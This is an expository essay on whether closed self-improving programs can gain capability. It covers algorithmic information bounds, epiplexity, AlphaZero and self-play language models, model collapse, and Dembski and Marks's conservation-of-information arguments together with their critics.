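Lu uses a separate result for missing facts. Suppose that two situations look the same to a program but require different answers. No rule can be right in both. For example, if a person privately chooses 0 or 1 and nothing the program can observe depends on the choice, the program isn't guaranteed to name it correctly. Generating its own training material doesn't help, however much it generates, because the material will be the same in both situations. One truthful message from the person is enough to solve the problem. This result is the exact-answer counterpart of Levin's law.

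Self-improvement can still help a program make better use of the messages it gets. Lu considers a learner that has to discover three hidden bits by asking a teacher whether the number of ones in a chosen group of bits is odd. If it asks about the first and second bits, then the first and third, then the second and third, the last question adds no information because the first two answers already determine its answer. The hidden bits 110 and 001 give the same three answers, so the learner still can't tell them apart. A better program would use its third question to ask about the first bit alone, which would determine all three bits.

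With 12 hidden bits, every learner needs at least 12 answers in the worst case, however it changes its own code between questions. But some learners can answer many likely questions before they have all 12. Lu tested this by making some questions much more common than others and then changing which ones were common. Lu measured the share of future questions, weighted by frequency, that the learner could already answer with certainty, and averaged it over the period before the learner had finished.

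| Method for choosing questions | Average share after the change |
|---|---|
| Fixed program | 9.4% |
| Program that revised itself | 49.7% |
| Simple rule that picks the best question for the current sample | 53.2% |

All three methods used exactly 12 answers and ended with no errors. The self-revising program did much better than the fixed one without getting more information from the teacher. However, the simple rule did even better in about a ninth of the computing time, so this is poor evidence that programs should rewrite themselves when a good ordinary method is available.

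### AlphaZero after one game and after 10^20

In his reply to Troynikov, Steve Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show the difference between having a method and having its results. He compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The source code is identical except for about four characters that set the number of games.

Specifying the number 10^20 takes at most about 80 bits, by the formula for specifying a number. If the program gets its random numbers from a fixed generator, the complexity of the network after 10^20 games is at most that of the program plus 80 bits and a constant. Yet the network plays almost at random after one game. That difference matters to someone who wants a good game of Go soon, because the remaining games would take over three million years at a million games per second.

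Byrnes accepts that if one AI builds a second, and the second does something, then in a sense the first did it. But he thinks this is a strange way to describe events, since the second AI really exists and can act at once.

The real programs needed far fewer than 10^20 games. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the same approach to several games. In results published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

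Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero studied human games, but their makers supplied the rules, the network design, the learning method and a lot of hardware. AlphaGo Zero could also rely on a Go position keeping its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of adjustable numbers. The short program for perfect chess takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, whereas AlphaZero's training produced a program that people could use.

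These games suit a closed program unusually well because their rules determine who wins, so the program can evaluate its own work without outside information.

### Language models that set their own problems

A program can also check its own answers in computer code and formal mathematics. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A code executor runs the programs and checks the answers. One seven-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from about 40% to about 50%.

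The researchers gave this system no collection of training problems, but they did give it the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder, already trained on a vast amount of human code and text, along with the executor, the three types of puzzle and the rules for rewarding good ones. The theorems count all of this as part of the seed, whose complexity could be billions of bits. Nobody knows how much of the gain came from the model learning to use methods from its human-written training data more reliably.

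Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, also from 2025, invents mathematical statements and tries to prove them. A program called Lean checks every proof. The system learns to propose statements that it can only just prove, so the problems become harder as it improves. It proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of formalised problems, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. It had more outside help than Absolute Zero, because its training included the LeanWorkbook statements, though not their proofs. It also started from a model that others had trained to write Lean proofs.

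Both systems show that a program can improve by computing and checking consequences of what it already has. We can't tell from either one how well a small seed without human text would do on the same tests.

### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues use to measure what a learner with limited computation can get from data, has an exact definition. Let X be a set of data and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data, and generate samples from those probabilities, within T steps. Choose the one that minimises

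length of P + average of log 1/P(X).

The first term is the number of bits in the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, P*, and "time-bounded entropy" is the second term for P*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the structure that the learner finds, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

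A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that gives each side a probability of ½ is the best model. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. Now suppose that a secure generator expands a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. The output contains little more than 256 bits of information, but no fast learner can do noticeably better than chance, so the time-bounded entropy is again close to a million bits. Here computation has created nearly a million bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure. (This assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.)

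To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train neural networks and record how quickly their predictions improve. The simpler of their two methods compares the number of bits needed to encode each piece of training data when the network first processed it with the number needed using the finished network, and adds up the differences. If a million symbols each needed two extra bits on average, the estimate is two million bits. These estimates are typically several times larger than those from the more rigorous method, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly. On a collection of small images, the researchers found that more than 99% of the information was random to the networks they trained.

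One of their experiments tests whether a learner needs a more complicated model when it has less computing power. They had networks predict a row of cells after 64 updates of rule 54, an elementary cellular automaton. Some networks produced the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. Using 2, 4 or 8 stages gave no advantage over the direct method. With 16 stages, each covering four updates, the networks did worse until they had a certain amount of computing power. Beyond that point, they suddenly gave a shorter total description of the data, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply.

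Finzi and colleagues think that the 16-stage networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Networks with too little computing power to do this had to learn the larger patterns that the rule produces, which takes a longer program. So extra computation first made the best model more complex and then simpler. The researchers expect this reversal to be uncommon with natural data, where the simple underlying program is usually far too slow to run.

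In another experiment, they trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Anyone can convert one format into the other, so the conversion adds no information. But the networks that saw the position first learned more structure. After further training on 50,000 examples, they were as good as the other networks at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. A closed program could make the same kind of change to its own stored data and train a better successor on the result.

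The theory doesn't yet explain how much structure computation can create. The paper proves that, if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. This guarantees only very slow growth. The researchers estimate much faster growth for natural data, but they base that estimate on experiments.

### Speed, unused deductions and copies

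Byrnes lists three things that an AI could use but doesn't: conclusions that follow from what it knows, data that it could download and study, and plans that it could carry out. For example, no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube when he wrote. A closed program has full access only to the conclusions. It can study data that it already stores but can't download more, and it can make plans but can't see how they turn out.

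Even without external input, a program has a huge number of conclusions left to draw from the information it already has. A program given the axioms of mathematics has not derived every theorem, and one given a thousand trial reports may never have compared them. A successor can draw such conclusions faster or choose better ones to look for.

A program can also rewrite its low-level code so that the same AI runs faster, but these gains may soon run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then optimises itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. A new algorithm can bring much larger gains, as with the determinant, but on some tasks performance has a limit. In checkers, for example, people have already worked out perfect play, so a successor could only find the same moves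 faster.

Byrnes also counts copying as self-improvement, since a million cooperating copies can do more than one, but Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement excludes merely adding more of the same hardware. A closed program can run only as many copies as its existing machines allow, and how much they help depends on the task. A million copies can check a million trial reports in the time one copy needs to check one. If they try every possible key, they can search keys only about 20 bits longer than one copy can in the same time. Extra copies don't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

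## Conservation-of-information arguments against evolution

Extra copies of a program add little to its chance of guessing a long key, so a search that does much better than blind guessing must have some other help. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an engineer, use this observation to argue that natural selection can't create the information in living things and only passes on information from an earlier source. Both belong to the intelligent design movement, which holds that the ultimate source is a mind.

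Their argument resembles the one about closed programs, but it measures probabilities rather than the lengths of programs.

### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare a search with blind guessing. Let p be the chance that a blind search finds its target, and q the chance that an assisted search does. The active information of the assisted search is

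log2(q/p).

One of their examples is a lock with five wheels of ten digits, which has 100,000 combinations. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. If someone knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times as high, so the active information is 5 bits. Active information can also be negative, such as when someone wrongly believes that all the digits are odd.

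A more famous example is Weasel, a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how small improvements add up. Its target is METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character phrase written in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. There are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40, so the improbability of hitting the target with a single random guess is about 133 bits.

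Dembski and Marks analyse a "partitioned search", which keeps every correct character and guesses the others again. After 100 rounds, each character has a 1 − (26/27)^100, or 97.7%, chance of being right, and the chance that all 28 are right is about 52%. A hundred blind guesses would have about an 8 × 10^−39 chance of success, so the active information is about 126 bits. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, gets a similar figure of 124 bits by comparing 10^40 blind tries with the 728 that one version of Dawkins's program needs.

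The help comes from the replies, which show after each round which characters are correct. With them, a program could find a phrase of any length in about 26 tries, by trying A in every position, then B, and so on. Without them, no program would have a better chance than one in 1.2 × 10^40 of guessing a randomly chosen phrase.

In *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers* (The Austringer, 2009), Wesley Elsberry objects that this isn't the algorithm Dawkins described. He also quotes Dawkins's warning that the example is misleading, because evolution has no distant target and selects only for immediate survival and reproduction.

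Active information also rises when a search makes more guesses. Dembski and Marks calculate that two blind guesses yield one more bit than a single guess, and by the same formula 1,024 guesses yield 10 more bits. Tom English, on his blog Bounded Theoretics (2009), replies that someone who repeats a random experiment a thousand times has done more work but used no more knowledge of the problem. A closed program can therefore gain active information by running longer, although it can't gain information about the outside world that way.

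### The cost of finding a good search

Dembski and Marks then ask how anyone finds a search that works. In the ID the Future podcast episode *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), Dembski imagines a single Easter egg hidden in a huge field. The right directions make it easy to find, but most possible directions lead elsewhere. A map could supply the right ones, but most possible maps mark the wrong place. He argues that each explanation of the success only moves the improbability back a step.

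A theorem by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks makes this precise. It represents a search by the probability that it ends at each possible outcome. Suppose a search is drawn at random, with all possible sets of probabilities equally likely. According to the restatement in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015), at most a fraction p/q of the searches reach the target with a probability of q or more. The average chance of success over all searches is p, and if more than p/q of them had a chance of at least q, they alone would push the average above p. So the probability of drawing a search with b or more bits of active information is at most 2^−b.

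Dembski and Marks (2010) show in *The Search for a Search* that finding a good search can require much more information than the search provides. Suppose the target is one square in a grid of 16. A search that finds it half the time has 3 bits of active information, since ½ is eight times the 1/16 chance of a random guess. But only one search in 32,768 is that good, so drawing one at random requires 15 bits of information. In general, with K possible outcomes and one target, the fraction of searches that succeed with a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1).

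The proof is geometric. With three outcomes, the possible sets of probabilities form a triangle. Those that give the target a probability of at least q form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides 1 − q times as long and therefore (1 − q)² times the area. Each further outcome adds a dimension and another factor of 1 − q.

The theorems are correct, but they treat the search as a random draw from all possible probability distributions. Felsenstein and English point out that most of these "searches" ignore fitness, and some prefer the least fit organisms. Natural selection is extremely rare among them, but that doesn't make it unlikely in a world where organisms reproduce and some survive better than others.

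Dembski extended the argument in a 2025 monograph, *The Law of Conservation of Information: Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information*. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares his law to the second law of thermodynamics because both state what can't happen. The second law concerns usable heat energy, while his concerns "formational order", the arrangement of parts. A CD of random noise and a CD of a Beethoven symphony may be the same thermally but differ in formational order.

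Dembski and Marks reject only the claim that evolution "can create information from scratch". In a passage that Barry quotes in *No Evo Challenge from Dembski*, they write that they are not challenging common descent, gradual change, or even natural selection as the main mechanism.

The monograph begins with the claim that programmers always had to put in the information that evolutionary programs produce. In the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, Roy asks how programmers could have put in solutions they didn't know. A commenter in the thread gives the example of the Steiner tree problem, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. The same code works on new sets of points, so it can't contain the answers. It does contain a test for shorter networks. The points and the test together determine the best network, and the program's contribution is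 to find it in a reasonable time.

Dembski also tried evolving words from the letter A through a standard computer word list, and found that no path led to TOFU. Commenters quickly found a path (A, O, OF, OFF, TOFF, TOFU) that used the word "toff", which presumably wasn't on his list. Whether evolution can reach something depends on which intermediate forms can survive, and we can't determine that for DNA from a word list or a theorem about random searches.

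### The No Free Lunch theorems

An earlier version of the argument, in Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, used theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose that a program looks for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point after another. If all possible functions are equally likely, every search method that never tests the same point twice does equally well on average. The points already tested give no clue about the others, just as two wrong combinations for a lock give no clue about what to try next. Dembski concluded that natural selection can beat blind search only if something has matched the fitness function to it. (A fitness function gives the reproductive success of each possible genome.)

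The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that a uniform average over all fitness functions describes a world very unlike ours. In that world, changing a single letter of DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Most human babies are healthy even though they are born with dozens of new mutations.

Wolpert reviewed the book and called its treatment of his theorems "written in jello", because it never properly specified the quantities in them. He added that the theorems concern a fixed function, whereas species change one another's fitness as they evolve.

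In a simple model by Felsenstein and English, an organism has 1,000 letters of DNA, so 3,000 other sequences differ from its own by one letter. In each generation, it moves to the fittest of these if that one is fitter than its current sequence. English simulated this with random fitness values, and the organism typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

They present this as far better than choosing a sequence at random, but they are comparing a process that examines thousands of sequences with a single random choice. The best of 5,000 random sequences would typically rank about as high. On a random fitness function, then, the organism's advantage comes from examining more sequences, which is the kind of advantage English himself calls work.

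A smooth fitness function makes a much bigger difference. Suppose every correct letter raises fitness. A random sequence already matches the target in about 250 places, so the organism needs about 750 steps, which take a little over two million comparisons. A blind search would need around 10^602 tries. Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes real fitness functions fairly smooth, because forces weaken with distance and most parts of a body interact only a little.

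Dembski and Marks answer these objections by defending the uniform average with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. They accept that smoothness helps, but count it as active information that must have come from somewhere. In the podcast, Dembski recalls Eugenie Scott, a defender of evolution, comparing selection to a technician who whites out a monkey's typing mistakes. He replied that the technician would have to know Shakespeare.

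This is a good reply to the comparison, since the technician corrects the text towards a known target. But cold weather kills badly adapted animals without any such target. If physics supplies the smoothness, selection works as biologists say it does. The remaining question is why the laws of physics are as they are, which Felsenstein and English suggest taking to cosmologists.

### Giving more weight to simple problems

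In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the principle of insufficient reason with Solomonoff's probabilities, which also require no specific knowledge but give more weight to simple problems. They study classification, where a program sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. If there are two labels and all problems are weighted equally, every program gets half of the unseen items wrong on average. They note that, under this equal weighting, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow.

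With Solomonoff's probabilities, some program guesses correctly more than half the time on average. Suppose there are 2^n items and the program has been given the labels of all but a fixed number of them. If every label so far is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. The problem in which all labels are 1 has a very short description, so its probability stays above some fixed value however large n is. The description of any other problem that fits the labels so far must specify which of the 2^n items are exceptions, so that problem's probability shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the labels so far are not all 1, the program can always guess 0 or always guess 1, whichever has the lower average error. That error is at most half, so the program's average error over both cases is below half.

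Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be small. They also warn that not every non-uniform choice of probabilities gives an advantage, and that optimisation, which is closer to evolution, is more complicated than classification. Their result does not prove that natural selection works, but it rules out the general conclusion that no method can beat any other without knowledge of the particular problem.

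How improbable a successful search seems depends heavily on the choice of probabilities. Suppose the target is a string of a million zeros. Blind guessing finds it with a probability of 2^−1,000,000, and a short program that prints zeros always finds it, so that program has a million bits of active information. By the theorem about drawing searches uniformly, the probability of drawing a search this good is at most 2^−1,000,000. But Solomonoff's method gives the string a probability of at least 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. If K is 100 bits, that probability is at least 2^−100.

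### Specified complexity

In *No Free Lunch*, Dembski also claimed that chance and natural laws can't produce "complex specified information". An object has complex specified information if it matches an independently given pattern that chance would be extremely unlikely to match. The amount in bits is −log2 of the probability of matching by chance. Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit replied that this isn't a standard quantity in information theory, that Dembski didn't define it consistently, and that his proof of its conservation fails.

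The result depends heavily on the probability estimate. For the flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria swim with, Dembski multiplied the chances of obtaining the parts, bringing them together and arranging them correctly. In *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (The Panda's Thumb, 2022), Jason Rosenhouse calls this model "flatly ridiculous" as an account of how a flagellum evolves, and says Dembski made no attempt to defend it biologically. In his answer to Rosenhouse, Dembski relies instead on the conservation theorems and writes that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information".

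The latest version of the quantity is algorithmic specified complexity, which *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026) describes as the length of a string minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Fewer than one in a million sequences of coin flips have more than 20 bits of it, by the counting argument for incompressible strings. A high value is therefore good evidence that a string didn't come from coin flips. It isn't evidence against a computation, though, because a short program can print a million zeros, which have nearly a million bits of algorithmic specified complexity.

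This measure ranks strings in the opposite order from the arguments against self-improvement. Troynikov assumes that a more capable program has a higher Kolmogorov complexity, while Dembski and Ewert treat low complexity in a long string as a sign of design. A closed program can do little to raise its Kolmogorov complexity, but it can easily produce a long string with low complexity.

The measure also doesn't reflect whether an organism would survive. The Panda's Thumb gives the example of a whale whose genes make it grow into an exact copy of a sequoia, which would score highly but not be well adapted. In biological examples, Dembski and Ewert also replace programs with short phrases such as "binds ATP", which no machine could run to produce the molecule. The measure subtracts the length of a description from the logarithm of a probability, and Cosgrove calls it "mathematically hybrid" in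 *Order, Organization, and Randomness*.

### Comparison with the limits on self-improvement

The output bound and Levin's law apply to self-improving programs, while the theorem about drawing searches is specific to Dembski and Marks's argument. They differ in what they limit and in how they treat selection:

| | Output bound | Levin's law | Search-cost theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Complexity of the output | Information about a target | Share of searches that beat blind search |
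| Target | None | Any string | Any set of outcomes |
| What it depends on | Universal machine, up to a constant | Universal machine, up to a constant | Probabilities given to outcomes and to searches |
| Selection by an outside environment | Input that can add complexity | Input that can add information about the target | Active information |

Some writers in the intelligent design movement also cite Levin's law that computation doesn't create information about something else, even with coin flips. They apply it to evolutionary algorithms by treating mutations as the coin flips and asking what information the fitness function contains. This is a correct use of the law. Random mutations alone would almost never give a genome much information about, say, the local climate.

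But when the climate determines which animals survive, it becomes an input. If snow makes dark hares easy prey, more of the surviving hares carry genes for white fur, so the population's genes contain information about the snow. Levin's law allows this because the information was in the environment. Biologists can agree with Dembski that selection transfers information and still reject his conclusion that the information must come from a mind.

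In *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, Devine raises the related objection that Dembski's original law amounts to the familiar statement that entropy can't decrease in a closed system, and so doesn't prevent order from increasing on Earth, which is an open system.

A closed program has no such environment. If it contains its own simulated world and fitness test, as in Yudkowsky's tournament of simulated organisms, both are part of the seed and can't add outside information. The conservation laws therefore restrict a closed program much more than they restrict life on Earth.

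### Chaitin's metabiology

Chaitin has tried to prove mathematically that evolution can continue without limit. In the model he calls metabiology, which he presented in *Proving Darwin* (2012), an organism is a program that takes no input, prints a whole number and halts. Its fitness is that number.

Chaitin's model has one organism at a time, a program that prints a number. A mutation is another program, which takes the organism's text as input and outputs a new organism. Coin flips choose the mutation, so a k-bit mutation has probability 2^−k. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one. Some mutations and some new organisms never halt, and no program can detect every such case. Chaitin therefore adds a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a program will halt.

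Let BB(N) be the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print. An organism that prints a larger number must be more than N bits long, and its Kolmogorov complexity must also be above N, give or take a constant. So if fitness, measured by the number printed, rises without limit, complexity must too.

Chaitin compares three ways to reach a fitness of about BB(N). Trying unrelated random programs takes around 2^N attempts, which is about 10^301 for N = 1,000. Choosing the best mutation at every step takes about N attempts, or a thousand for the same N. Random mutation with selection takes between N² and N³, or between a million and a billion.

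The proof uses organisms that contain an estimate of the halting probability, the chance that a machine halts if coin flips supply its program. Each organism runs all programs side by side until the combined probability of those that have halted reaches its estimate. It then prints a number larger than any of them printed. A higher estimate makes the organism run until more programs have halted, so it prints a larger number, but if the estimate exceeds the true halting probability, the organism runs forever.

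The k-th mutation in the proof adds 2^−k to the organism's estimate of the halting probability. If the new estimate is still below the true value, the organism halts and its fitness rises. If not, the oracle determines that the organism will never halt, and selection discards it. When the mutations occur in order, each result reveals one more binary digit of the halting probability. After N digits, the organism can compute which programs of up to N bits halt, and can print a number of about BB(N).

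Specifying the k-th of these mutations takes only about log k + 2 log log k bits, so it comes up about once in k(log k)² attempts, apart from a constant factor. Waiting for the first N mutations in order takes roughly N²(log N)² / 2 attempts, which is less than N³ when N is large.

The model uses two outside resources, random bits and the halting oracle. The random bits are used to choose mutations, but a fixed program could do this too by trying the useful mutations in order. Selection requires the oracle, because without it no program could always tell a slow organism from one that will never halt. Random bits alone could still make the organisms more complex, but they would have only about a 2^−N chance of supplying N digits of the halting probability.

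## How the arguments have fared in debates about an intelligence explosion

Few people on either side of the debate about an intelligence explosion have relied on these theorems. Sceptics have mostly pointed to failed attempts or to the need for contact with the world, and defenders have mostly argued about how fast returns diminish.

### The bootstrap fallacy and Yampolskiy's survey

In 2007, a year before Mahoney's post, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall reported in *Self-improving AI: An Analysis* that the idea of a program improving itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy" after half a century of failed attempts to build one. Those failures were weak evidence that such a program is impossible. Researchers had also failed by 2007 to write a program that could beat the best Go players, but DeepMind succeeded in 2016.

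Hall worried instead that a program might need more than human ability before it could start improving itself, a problem Yampolskiy describes as a catch-22. Hall also thought that an AI would do better to earn money with useful work and buy better hardware and software than to redesign itself, because it couldn't compete with specialists such as Intel. Such an AI would take in a great deal from outside, so the theorems about closed programs wouldn't apply to it.

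Yampolskiy brought Mahoney's claims from the mailing list into the academic literature in a 2015 survey. He states the claim about what a Turing machine can output in one sentence, using the original form that members of the list had already corrected in 2008. He gives even less space to the premise that connects complexity to ability. He calls it an open problem whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", and with the words "and so" he assumes what Troynikov later tried to prove.

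These claims are among more than a dozen obstacles listed in the survey, and several of the others have similar gaps. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program would ever answer a given question correctly. Yampolskiy concludes that a search through all programs couldn't test its candidates for intelligence, though he notes that the theorem doesn't cause this problem for programs designed with a specific goal in mind. The theorem also doesn't prevent a search from running each candidate for a minute on a fixed set of problems and recording the score.

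Elsewhere in the survey, Yampolskiy uses Kolmogorov complexity to support nearly the opposite conclusion. He conjectures that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will reach it by different routes and then shorten their code to gain speed, until they all arrive at the smallest program with that much ability. His reason is doubtful, because shorter programs are often slower. But if the most capable program is very short, a limit on complexity wouldn't prevent a seed program from writing it.

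Yampolskiy expects self-improvement to run into limits eventually, but he thinks those limits are probably so far above present abilities that a program that reached them would still look superintelligent to us.

### Arguments that did without the theorems

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the explosion argument carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If each AI can build one slightly more capable than itself, after enough generations the result is far more capable than any human. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.

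Suppose we can measure capability on some scale and each generation gains 10%. After 100 generations, capability has grown nearly 14,000-fold. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow. The chain bound on Kolmogorov complexity is compatible with both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the proportionality thesis is true.

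Chalmers also considered the possibility that the abilities people care about don't correlate with the ability to design better software. A chain of ever better programmers might then never produce a better scientist.

In a 2012 reply, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world through senses and actions, so it couldn't develop inside a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to come from a network of people and machines, which he called the Global Brain. His conclusion is close to what Levin's law implies about facts a program has never observed, but he based it on theories of embodied cognition. His claim is also stronger than Levin's law supports, since a closed program can become very good at mathematics or chess.

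François Chollet, who created a widely used tool for building neural networks, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its environment and culture. He added that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of researchers grows exponentially, because bottlenecks offset the extra effort. He also used one theorem, the No Free Lunch theorem, to argue that no intelligence is truly general. Häggström's objection to Dembski applies here too, because the problems that people and machines face are far more orderly than the average possible problem.

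Yudkowsky, a defender of the intelligence explosion thesis, dismissed the argument from Kolmogorov complexity in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated the main question as an empirical one about how much further improvement a mind gets when it reinvests its gains. One of his examples was the evolution of human intelligence, in which successive advances didn't seem to take longer and longer. The example is suggestive, but it tells us little about closed programs, because natural selection had an environment to test every change.

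### Model collapse

The question took a new form once language models began producing text that later models might train on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before. The output degraded over the generations, an effect called model collapse. When prompted with a passage about medieval architecture, for example, the ninth-generation model produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

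Suppose, for example, that a model produces 1,000 different sentences, all equally often. Its successor trains on 1,000 sentences drawn at random from that output and copies their frequencies exactly. Each sentence has a 37% chance of never being drawn, in which case no later model in the chain can produce it.

Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, gives an exact formula for the loss. He measures diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each successor trains on N samples, every generation multiplies the expected diversity by

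1 − 1/N.

With 1,000 samples per generation, an average of 37% of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations, and less than 1% remains after 5,000. But if the first training set has 1,000 samples and each later set is twice as large as the one before, the expected loss is about 0.2%, even over infinitely many generations.

This is a statistical result about one way of training successors, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. In the example, complexity typically rises at first. A description of the original model needs only the 1,000 sentences and the fact that they are equally common. A description of its successor must also include how often each sentence was drawn, which takes about 1,900 more bits. These bits come from the random draws, and the model gets worse.

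A program can also avoid model collapse without new outside data by keeping its original training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that error stays below a fixed limit when each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. The output bound and Levin's law, by contrast, apply to any training method, and neither implies that a successor must be worse than its predecessor.

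### Two versions of Zenil's argument

Hector Zenil, who studies algorithmic information at King's College London, drew a much stronger conclusion from model collapse in the first version of his paper. He considered a chain of models in which each gets a share α of its training data fresh from the world and the rest from the previous model. He argued that an autonomous AI would eventually rely almost entirely on its own output, so α would shrink towards zero and the chain would lose diversity and drift away from reality. He called the hope of endless self-improvement from a system's own output "mathematically unsound" under current training methods.

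The September 2026 revision corrects two claims that were too strong. One was that the share of fresh data has to stay above some fixed minimum. Each round of training multiplies the gap between the model and the world by 1 − α, where α is the share of fresh data in that round, so the result depends on the combined effect of all the rounds. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then after 999 rounds the share has fallen to 1/1000 and the gap to 1/1000 of its original size. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. In general, the gap shrinks toward zero if the shares add up to infinity.

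This calculation assumes that each model learns its training mixture exactly. If every generation adds a random error of the same size, the errors in the first example build up faster than the fresh data removes them, and the training sets would also have to grow to prevent this. So the drift that Zenil described in the first version occurs under some conditions, but a shrinking share of fresh data isn't enough to cause it.

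The other claim was that a learner that favours short programs can escape the data-processing inequality, Shannon's counterpart to Levin's law. Zenil had reasoned that such a learner has an extra input, the list of all programs in order of length. But that list is the same whatever the world is like, so it contains no information about it. The revision accepts that both laws remain fully valid.

In his own example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and prefers short programs might choose "print the even numbers", which predicts 10 and 12. Infinitely many other programs print the same four numbers and then continue differently. The short program is a good guess, and more computing time can help a learner find it, but only further observations can confirm it.

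The remaining thesis is much narrower. If a model learns only to match its predecessor's output, the best possible result is an exact copy. Limited samples or imperfect training will make the copy differ, but nothing in the process favours improvements. Zenil concludes that self-improvement needs a standard of success other than agreement with the current model, such as a measurement, a proof checker or the rules of a game.

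Zenil's thesis is correct, but it rules out very little. Absolute Zero and the Self-play Theorem Prover both check their answers, so the thesis doesn't apply to them. Zenil also uses "closed" in a different sense from the theorems. He doesn't count a program that plays chess against itself as closed, even if it needs no outside input, because the rules of chess stay fixed however the program changes. His thesis therefore allows many programs that are closed in the theorems' sense to improve.

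Zenil also argues that an intelligence explosion would need "symbolic model synthesis", meaning building explicit hypotheses, such as equations or programs, and testing their consequences. A neural network that learned to do this internally would count. That makes the claim hard to test, because people could describe almost any system that kept making discoveries as doing it. Despite the paper's subtitle, "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", he gives no date or probability for a singularity.

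### An experiment with hidden rules

Zenil compared checking a rule against real data with checking it against its own predictions, using 48 binary sequences. Each came from a hidden rule in a list of 11,250. A program received the first eight bits, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received one more bit of evidence in each of 14 rounds. The test had three versions. In the closed version, the program's chosen rule supplied the new bit. In the second, the bit came from a random position in the real sequence, and in the third, it came from the position where the remaining candidate rules disagreed most.

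| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The real sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The real sequence, at the most informative position | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement alone didn't reveal which ones were improving.

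Picking out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the closed version had eight, so no closed method would reliably have found the rule. The result therefore illustrates Levin's law rather than a special weakness of training on one's own output. Comparing the other two versions is more informative. Both received 14 true bits, but the one that chose its questions found the rule in about five rounds on average, while the other took about seven.

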